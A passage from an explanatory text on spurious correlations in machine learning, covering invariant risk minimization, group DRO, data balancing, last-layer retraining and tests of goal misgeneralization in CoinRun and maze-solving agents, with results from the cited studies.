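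Arjovsky and colleagues had proved their own guarantee for linear models, but it requires even more environments. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs), the number of environments must exceed d − r + d/r. For 100 inputs and a rank of 10, that means more than 100 environments. In their experiments, two were often enough, and they left the question of when this happens to later work.

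Rosenfeld and colleagues raise a stronger objection for nonlinear networks, which can treat familiar and unfamiliar pictures differently. They describe a classifier that uses only the stable features when the environment-dependent features look like those of any training environment, and otherwise uses all the features, as an ordinary classifier would. Nearly all training examples meet that condition, so the penalty is tiny. With 100 environment-dependent features, one version of this classifier departs from the ideal one on fewer than four training examples in a million. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary classifier on nearly every example, and it gets almost all of them wrong if the correlations there are reversed strongly enough.

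This proves that such a classifier exists and scores well, but gradient descent may not find it, because the rule is complicated and training tends to find simpler ones. The result still extends the earlier criterion to penalties. An objective that depends only on a network's scores in training can't separate two networks that give the same scores there, however it combines them. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method can guarantee nothing far from the training environments, where it was supposed to improve on ordinary training.

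### How different the environments must be

Two environments that differ sharply may be more useful than ten with nearly the same statistics. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much environments differ with a number γ, the *environment separation*. To calculate γ, we take each value of the intended features, find the spurious feature whose average differs most between any two environments, and square that difference. We then average the squares over all the values and take the square root.

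Their clearest results are for a linear model in which each spurious feature equals the label times a strength, plus noise, and only the strengths depend on the environment. If the strengths are the same everywhere, γ is zero, and no amount of data can identify the intended features from their stability. When the strengths do differ, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

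k × (d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and k the number that belong to the intended features. With fewer than half the critical number of examples, every method has a large error in the worst case. With more than twice that number, the error of the best method shrinks as data accumulate. Because γ enters as a square, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the required number of examples by 36.

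A large γ is not sufficient, since it can come from a single feature that varies a lot while others hardly vary. The formula assumes that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold. Fewer may be enough for simpler data. Zhou and colleagues' simulations usually had 16 spurious features and only four environments, but each feature was a separate input that an algorithm could check on its own. In these simulations, the algorithm identified 20% of the intended features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

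Even when the data contain enough information, extracting it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct data from which an exhaustive search can recover the intended feature with a manageable number of examples. They prove that any fast algorithm (one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size) that did the same could also find a hidden combination of a few inputs that predicts the label. They assume that no fast algorithm can solve this second problem, and their conclusion that none can solve the first depends on that assumption. The assumption resembles a well-known one about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but doesn't follow from it. The result also concerns the worst case, so ordinary photographs may be much easier. In separate simulations, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best fast method with up to 27 times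 fewer examples.

Their results on real pictures are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, invariant risk minimization had a worst-group accuracy of 74% in a "low-diversity" setting and 86% in a "high-diversity" one. But the high-diversity setting also removed the correlation between bird and background that the environments had shared. Ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%, so most of the improvement probably came from decorrelation. On Coloured MNIST, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 61% even with γ at zero. The environments are then identical and contain no information about which feature is stable, so the penalty must have helped for some other reason.

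### Tests on other data

The largest comparison with ordinary training was discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven collections of pictures, including the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. Each time, they held out one environment for testing and trained on the others. They gave every method the same network, the same random changes to the pictures and the same amount of tuning:

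| Test | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Average over seven collections | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Camera traps | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. In the first three rows, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy on spare pictures from the training environments. The last row shows how much this choice affected the Coloured MNIST results. These figures average over three choices of test environment, so they aren't comparable with the original ones. On spare training pictures, a network that uses colour gets about 85% right and one that uses only shape gets at most 75%, so choosing by accuracy favours the networks that the penalty affected least. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without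 a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

The environments in the other six collections differ in how the pictures look, such as whether they are photographs or cartoons, but probably not in how a picture's content relates to its label. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the method is not a general solution for unfamiliar pictures, but weaker evidence about data in which a known correlation changes strength.

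Tests of that second kind have gone better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reported results for book reviews, news articles and film plots. The researchers created spurious features in three ways. In the first, they inserted extra words chosen according to the label. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they inserted nothing and kept mainly texts in which an existing feature matched the label. The first and third kinds of feature matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data.

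Invariant risk minimization did better than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with inserted words, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. The method was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training on new texts like those in training, where the spurious feature was still useful. The benefit generally shrank as the two training environments became more similar, and with identical environments the method was equivalent to ordinary training.

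Grunenwald and colleagues also studied a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They paired a typically male profession with a typically female one and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 0% in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

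The penalty worked less well with a feature that had its own meaning. One experiment used film reviews in which the name Morgan Freeman was linked to positive opinions and Adam Sandler to negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unedited reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A penalty a tenth as strong raised average test accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but left the classifier much more sensitive to the names.

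These conditions suit the method. Each test had one main spurious feature and two environments where its strength differed. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which leaves little room for the nonlinear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. Earlier studies that they review had mixed results. In natural language inference, treating genres of text as environments gave limited benefits, while environments built around a known bias worked better. A designer can in principle use this method without naming the spurious feature, but in the experiments where it worked best, someone knew the feature and had arranged for it to vary.

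### Whether the intended feature is the stable one

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A designer who wants a system to recognize cows has a different criterion, that the system should respond to the animal. The two criteria pick out the same feature in Coloured MNIST only because of how often each feature was set to agree with the label. If colour had agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and shape 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, the same calculation would have rejected shape and kept colour.

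A spurious feature may not vary across the training environments. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of cases in both training environments, its best weight would be 0.7 in both. The classifier from ordinary training would already be optimal in both, so the penalty would be zero. Similarly, photographers may prefer green pastures equally in every country the designer samples. Even a feature that is stable across many environments may not be stable in the next one. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous range of environments in which even infinitely many training environments, covering the first quarter of the range, don't reveal which features remain stable over the rest. They can rule this out only by assuming that the environments change in a particularly regular way.

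How well an intended feature predicts the label may also vary between environments. If people in one country label pictures less carefully, an animal's shape will agree with its label less often there. Differences in how common the classes are have a similar effect. Suppose a shape detector is right about 75% of cows and 75% of camels. Where the two animals are equally common, a cow-like shape means a cow 75% of the time. Where only a fifth of the animals are cows, it means a cow only 43% of the time, because 15% of the pictures are cows identified correctly (0.2 × 0.75) and 20% are camels mistaken for cows (0.8 × 0.25). The detector works equally well in both places, but it would still incur the penalty for instability. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes equally common in their environments, which avoids this problem.

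Sometimes more than one feature is stable. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each predict the label with constant reliability whenever they are present. One is present more often in the training environments than it will be later. Even the full, unrelaxed method selects this feature because it has the lower training loss, although the other does better in the worst environment. The researchers conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what we know about all the environments, including unseen ones.

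The reason for expecting intended features to be stable is causal. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause x affects an outcome y, which in turn affects a third quantity z:

y = x + noise, z = y + noise with a variance of 1

When x and the noise in y both have a variance of 10, the best prediction of y from x and z gives them weights of 1/11 and 10/11. When both variances are 20, the weights are 1/21 and 20/21. The best prediction from x alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. z, an effect of y, predicts y better than its cause x does, but only x has a constant relationship with y. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, across all the environments their theory allows, the invariant predictor uses only the direct causes of the label.

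Designers often want a system to use effects of the label, however. A tumour causes a shadow on an X-ray, and a system that predicts the result of a biopsy should respond to the shadow. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" partly because a feature caused by the label has a real causal connection to it.

Causes can vary in strength too. Flower colour affects how often pollinators visit a monkeyflower, but pink does better than yellow-orange only where bumblebees are common enough. A biologist who kept only the traits with the same selection gradient in every valley would discard colour, even though there is selection for it in most valleys.

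The designer also chooses how to divide the data into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can make the intended feature unstable. In the extreme case, a designer could put all the digits whose shape matches their label in one environment and the rest in another. Shape would then give the right label every time in the first environment and never in the second, so the penalty would push the model to discard shape.

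## Group-robust objectives, balancing and retraining the last layer

A designer who knows the spurious feature can label it in the training data, then use the labels to give more weight to conflict examples, where the feature misleads, to discard some of the other examples, or to retrain only part of the network on balanced data. All three approaches have greatly improved accuracy on conflict examples. They work less well when conflict examples are very rare, and they usually depend on someone identifying those examples.

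### The groups in Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds to test such methods. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background:

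| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, to provide enough pictures to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so the rare groups hardly affect the average. One ordinarily trained network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% in its worst group.

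### Minimizing the largest group loss

In the average loss, each group counts in proportion to its size. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

largest group loss = max(average loss in group 1, …, average loss in group m)

The name refers to the range of data the network might later be used on, which here is any mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the largest group loss is low, the network will therefore do reasonably well however common each group becomes.

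Suppose that the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures and misleads in the other 5%. One network relies on the background and another on the bird:

| Network relies on | Loss on the 95% | Loss on the 5% | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.195 | 2.0 |
| bird | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training on average loss favours the network that relies on the background, and would do so until the misleading pictures made up about 8% of the data. Training on the worst-group objective favours the other network, whatever share of the data each group makes up. The two networks have different losses on the same pictures, so by the earlier criterion training can select for one response over the other, and the objective determines which.

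To minimize the largest loss, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight and adjust these weights during training. The group weights start out equal, and each step goes as follows:

1. Choose a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × loss on the example).
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the network's own weights downhill on the example's loss, with the gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

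For the network that relies on the background, with a step size of 0.1, one update for each group multiplies the weights by e^0.01 and e^0.2, which changes them from 0.5 each to about 0.45 and 0.55. After ten updates for each group, they would be 0.13 and 0.87 if the network stayed the same, but in practice it would change because the misleading pictures would increasingly dominate the gradient. For the network that relies on the bird, the two losses are equal and the weights stay even. An earlier algorithm always trained on the group with the largest current loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

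A simpler method is to fix the group weights in advance so that every group counts equally. This would be enough in the example, since the network that relies on the background would then have an average loss of 1.05. But equal weights don't account for some groups being harder to learn than others. If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the network's parameters, some choice of fixed group weights always leads to the same solution as the worst-group objective. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two training examples where no fixed weights work. In the best solution, the larger of the two losses is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution where it is 1.0.

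The difference also appeared in their experiments. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with equal group weights and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, it was 83.3% with equal weights and 88.9% with group DRO. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions. There, equal weights gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training, and group DRO gave 77.7%.

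### Why large networks need strong regularization

Group DRO did not reach these accuracies with standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues found that it also needed strong *regularization*, meaning any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They tried two kinds. One was a penalty on the sum of squared weights, up to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and the other was stopping after a single pass through the data. These are the worst-group accuracies on new pictures:

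| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the networks classified nearly every training picture correctly in every group, partly by memorizing the rare ones. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so both objectives were already near their minimum. Under the strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit every picture. Those trained the ordinary way misclassified many of the rare ones, and their training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

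After memorizing its one conflict example, the simple classifier with private inputs scored −0.33 on new ones. Weighting that example as heavily as all the ordinary examples together would not change this result, because upweighting an example, like duplicating it, leaves the maximum-margin classifier the same.

Giving the conflict example extra weight does change the beginning of training. At first, its gradient on the colour weight cancels the gradient from the ordinary examples, so the colour weight doesn't move. As the classifier memorizes the conflict example, that example's gradient shrinks and the colour weight grows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier gets new conflict examples right for about nine steps and wrong afterwards, so stopping early would help.

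Deep networks don't follow this theory exactly. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% without extra regularization, even though the networks trained with and without group DRO both fitted the training data perfectly.

Even a regularized network is less accurate on new pictures than on its training pictures, and the gap is larger for small groups. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. If C is 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

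### Balancing the data

An even simpler method, which the work on memorization suggested, is to discard examples from the larger groups. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, and the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

Unlike extra weight, *subsampling* changes which examples the classifier has to fit. Suppose the classifier with private inputs trains on one conflict example and only one ordinary example. Using colour no longer reduces how much it has to memorize, because colour would make one example easier to fit and the other harder by the same amount. The smallest weights that fit both examples include a colour weight of zero, and the score on a new conflict example is 0.11 instead of −0.33.

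Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods after trying 50 combinations of settings for each:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Equal group weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

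On the two image datasets, balancing did about as well as group DRO, and subsampling was several times faster. Ordinary training also did far better than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Idrissi and colleagues had chosen its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data kept aside for such choices), so tuning the settings carefully can matter as much as choosing the objective.

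Their results also support the memorization explanation. When they allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 12 points with equal weights and 10.3 with group DRO, but only 1.5 with subsampling.

MultiNLI was the exception. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling keeps fewer than 5% of the pairs to remove a fairly mild correlation. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO did better on MultiNLI because it can correct such a correlation without discarding so much data.

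### Finding the groups from a network's mistakes

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first network's mistakes instead of these labels. They train the first network normally for a limited time and identify the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on the same data, with those examples repeated many times.

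Because networks often learn the spurious feature first, their early mistakes are mostly conflict examples. If the first network trained for too long, it would memorize these examples and the list of mistakes would be empty.

On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with full labels. When Liu and colleagues replaced every listed picture with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed, so the list seems to work mainly as a rough substitute for group labels.

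The method still needs group labels for the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%, lower than for ordinary training with well-chosen settings. About 119 labelled pictures were enough to choose good settings, but with half that number worst-group accuracy was only 76.0%. In every method Idrissi and colleagues tried, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points without group labels in the validation set. Training twice was also barely better than ordinary training in their comparison, at 74.1% against 73.5% over four datasets.

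### Retraining only the last layer

In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer usually combines them the way the simple classifier combined shape and colour. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples from the validation data, with equal numbers from each group.

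Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds and CelebA results are close to those of group DRO, although the earlier layers were unchanged. On Waterbirds, those layers must already have contained enough information about the birds.

To see what the networks had learned before retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained them on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them with the birds on a plain grey background:

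| Training pictures | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without conflict examples correctly classified about 94% of the birds in its worse class once the background was removed. These networks still had their original last layers, so their predictions already depended on the bird, but on conflict pictures the background often outweighed it.

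Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's score is close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background. Suppose a waterbird adds 1 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 1.5. The total is −0.5, so the network classifies the picture as a landbird, though it would classify the same bird correctly on a grey background. If retraining reduces the effect of the forest to −0.2, the total becomes 0.8 and the classification is correct. Retraining on the balanced pictures mainly changed how much the bird counted compared with the background, because the network could already recognize waterbirds.

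Low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network learned the spurious correlation. The network in the last row of the table trained only on birds against grey backgrounds, so its training pictures could not have taught it to associate water with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2%, perhaps because it had never had to ignore a background.

### Representing a feature and using it

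Here, a network *represents* a feature if a simple classifier can detect the feature from the network's internal activity. It *uses* the feature if changing the feature changes its answers. The Waterbirds networks did both, but they had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before seeing any Waterbirds pictures, so their ability to recognize birds may have come from ImageNet.

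Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without ImageNet. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. The bottom image was the intended feature, and the digit was the spurious one. When the two always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit and got 0% right in the worst group. Yet a new last layer, trained on balanced examples, could often identify the bottom image with high accuracy. In those cases, the networks had represented the intended feature without using it in their predictions.

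This did not work when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognize than a digit. When the correlation was perfect, the network's features could not be used to tell reliably whether the photograph showed a car or a truck, but they could when just 1% of the training pictures were conflict examples. A few conflict examples can therefore help a network represent a feature even if they don't lead it to rely on that feature.

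Retraining the last layer also has limits when the earlier layers strongly favour the wrong feature. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to follow an object's texture when texture and shape conflict, and one followed the shape in only 21.4% of such pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. A network may also discard useful information before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) instead retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

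### Balancing thousands of words

Waterbirds has one known spurious feature, but ordinary text contains thousands of words that may be correlated with the label. In SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, 2,368 training pairs that contain "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not, although the word alone should not determine the answer. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to remove such correlations for all common words at once. They weighted the training examples so that each of these words would occur about equally often with each label. For SNLI, this involved 3,866 words.

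The weights reduced the correlations without eliminating them. The average difference between a word's label frequencies and equal frequencies fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 in a dataset of possible duplicate questions. The strongest correlations often fell much more. In a fourth dataset, MNLI, which already had little of this bias, the weights made the correlations worse, so Serrano and colleagues left it out of the training experiments.

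They then trained language models on the weighted data and tested them on examples containing the most biased words. For each word, they compared accuracy on examples with its usual label and examples with other labels. If a model's errors had nothing to do with these words, the probability of differences as large as those they found would be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the SNLI models and 10⁻⁵ for the duplicate-question models. The evidence of bias was weaker than before the weighting but still very strong. These probabilities don't measure the size of the remaining bias, since even a small difference can produce a very low probability when the test set is large.

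The models had been pretrained on other text, which could have caused the bias. To check this, Serrano and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and these were biased too. In the third dataset, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, only the networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias.

One explanation is that weighting examples does not add new ones. If "nobody" were the only word to balance, each of its 13 exceptions would need about 364 times as much weight as each contradiction. A model could easily memorize those 13 sentences, and they would cover very little of the variety among such sentences. Some exceptions may also have poor labels.

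Another explanation is that the weights created new correlations. Serrano and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of neighbouring words from each dataset and found that the pairs' average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI, and also rose in the other two datasets. A model could use the pairs to recover much of the information that single words no longer provided. They conclude that changing the training data may not be enough to remove such biases. Their experiments support this for weighting existing examples, but did not test whether new or edited examples would work better.

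### When the groups are very small

Results on Waterbirds have improved little since 2022, and Kirichenko and colleagues' 92.9% is still about as good as Yadav and colleagues' result with generated backgrounds. Recent work has helped more where conflict examples are rarer or unlabelled.

Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under such conditions in April 2026. In most of their datasets, the smallest groups had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The spurious features were the brightness of the background, the strength of a watermark, gender and the colouring of slides from different hospitals. A medical dataset of ovarian follicles, where the follicle's size is the spurious feature, had larger groups. These are the worst-group accuracies with correct group labels and, in the first four rows, a spurious feature that matched the label 98% of the time:

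| Task | Pictures in smallest training group | Before correction | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 8 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Smiling | 8 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Blond hair | 8 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Cancer in tissue | 8 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Stage of a follicle | 93 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did well only on the follicles, where it had 372 balanced pictures to learn from instead of 32. Delzer and Bender also put it at a disadvantage by reusing training pictures for the balanced set, which usually works less well than using new ones, and by using networks that had not been pretrained on ImageNet. They applied group DRO after the networks had already learned the spurious feature, instead of from the start.

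A group with only two validation pictures can have a measured accuracy of only 0%, 50% or 100%, which made choosing between trained networks very unreliable. Some corrections did better with unreliable group labels than with correct ones, probably because of chance in which network was chosen.

Correct group labels were also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by clustering heatmaps of which parts of an image influenced the network's answer, but on four of nine datasets the resulting labels were too poor to use. The method that generates counterexamples does not need group labels, which helps explain why it did best overall in their study.

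Two of the other methods in the study act on the network's representation of the spurious feature. Both compare examples with and without the feature to find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to it. One then removes the activity along that direction from every example, while the other leaves it in place and penalizes the network if its answers depend on it. In eight of nine tests, worst-group accuracy was at least as high with the penalty as with removal. A network can therefore rely less on a spurious feature while still representing it. These methods also need labels for the feature.

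Groups get smaller when there are several spurious features. With two classes and three binary spurious features, there are 16 groups. If each feature matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail to match it in only one example in 8,000. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would probably contain no such example, and neither balancing nor group DRO can give weight to an empty group.

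Dividing the data more finely than necessary can also lower worst-group accuracy, but it can still be worthwhile if the designer is unsure which feature matters. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing the gender label with one for lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender directly and 37.8% for ordinary training.

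## What a decorrelated training run shows about its target

Suppose a designer separates two features in the training data, trains a network and finds that it does well. Call the intended feature F and the spurious one G. To conclude that the target of training was responding to F, the designer needs four claims:

1. F and G came apart in training.
2. Responding to F therefore had a lower loss than responding to G.
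3. The trained network responds to F.
4. It does so because training selected for responding to F, and not for responding to some third feature H that still goes with F.

A designer can check the first three by looking at the data, calculating losses and testing the network. The fourth is harder to check because H may be something nobody has thought of.

### Whether the features came apart, and which response had the lower loss

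If every training example has labels for both features, counting the examples where they conflict shows whether the features were decorrelated. Edited examples need more care, because an edit can leave the spurious feature in place. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used an image generator to change misleading backgrounds and another model to check the results. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check had actually changed the type of background.

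Conflict examples also need the right labels. Suppose the bird in a picture always determines the correct label, and a watermark that nobody has decorrelated agrees with the label 90% of the time. If faulty edits put the wrong kind of bird in more than 10% of the pictures and keep the old labels, the bird predicts the label less reliably than the watermark does. In Alavi's simple model, the classifier then gets new conflict examples wrong. The classifier tolerated fewer faulty edits in a test with real photographs, where a 5% rate of faulty edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi attributes this to the unequal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which lower the calculated tolerance to 3%.

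When responding to the intended feature F gives a lower loss than responding to the spurious feature G, training can select for F. But the difference may be too small to affect the network before training stops, and a network that uses G and memorizes the exceptions can have an equally low loss. The designer therefore has to test the trained network to find out which feature it uses.

### Testing which feature a network responds to

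The simplest test uses conflict examples that the network did not train on and so cannot have memorized. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the right-hand end showed that the agents were mostly not heading for it. But the coin had always been next to a wall during training, so the agents might have learned to move right or to move to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

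The agent's network had two outputs, and a single training run with one reward gave them different proxies. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates the return still to come, which helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell afterwards, but the actor kept moving the agent right.

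No wall was permeable in training, so moving right and moving to the wall earned the same reward, and training cannot have selected for one over the other. The test shows only which of the two the agent does.

A test can also mislead if the tester describes the features wrongly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, and they went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agents appeared to have learned to follow colour instead of shape.

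In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a different explanation. A network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, as if they now preferred shape to colour. They had probably learned to use the green grid, where a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training. Other agents still chose the gem, probably because they used the red grid, where a green line hardly shows.

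Against a black background, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The experiment on colour and shape had therefore partly measured a third feature, an object's brightness in one colour grid.

These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the levels they saw. A test of one agent therefore may not apply to another trained the same way. Some differences are also rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

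In image classification, generated pictures can replace collected conflict examples. Cohen et al. (2025), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, alter a picture until one classifier changes its answer, then show the altered picture to a second classifier. For example, if changes that affect a gender classifier also affect a hair-colour classifier, the second probably relies on something related to gender. The method detected weaker spurious correlations in networks trained with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

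Measuring how much the score changes is also better than checking whether the answer changes. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight artificial spurious features, then randomized one feature at a time. The answers rarely changed, because the other seven features outweighed the altered one. A test based on changed answers found no spurious features in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the score found all eight.

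### Changing a network from the inside

A designer can also intervene on a network's internal activity. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a region at the top right of the maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes, each with a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close, so the descriptions "responds to cheese" and "responds to the corner" were both partly true.

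About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of internal values) that seemed to track the cheese. To check this, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in those channels with values from another maze:

- When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes.
- When the cheese was in the same place in both, the action changed in 11%.

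The second comparison is a control, like cutting a widowbird's tail and gluing it back together. It shows how much disruption comes from replacing the values at all, or from other information the channels carry. The difference between 40% and 11% is good evidence that the agent uses these channels to locate the cheese.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 internal values at that point in the network to a high number. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

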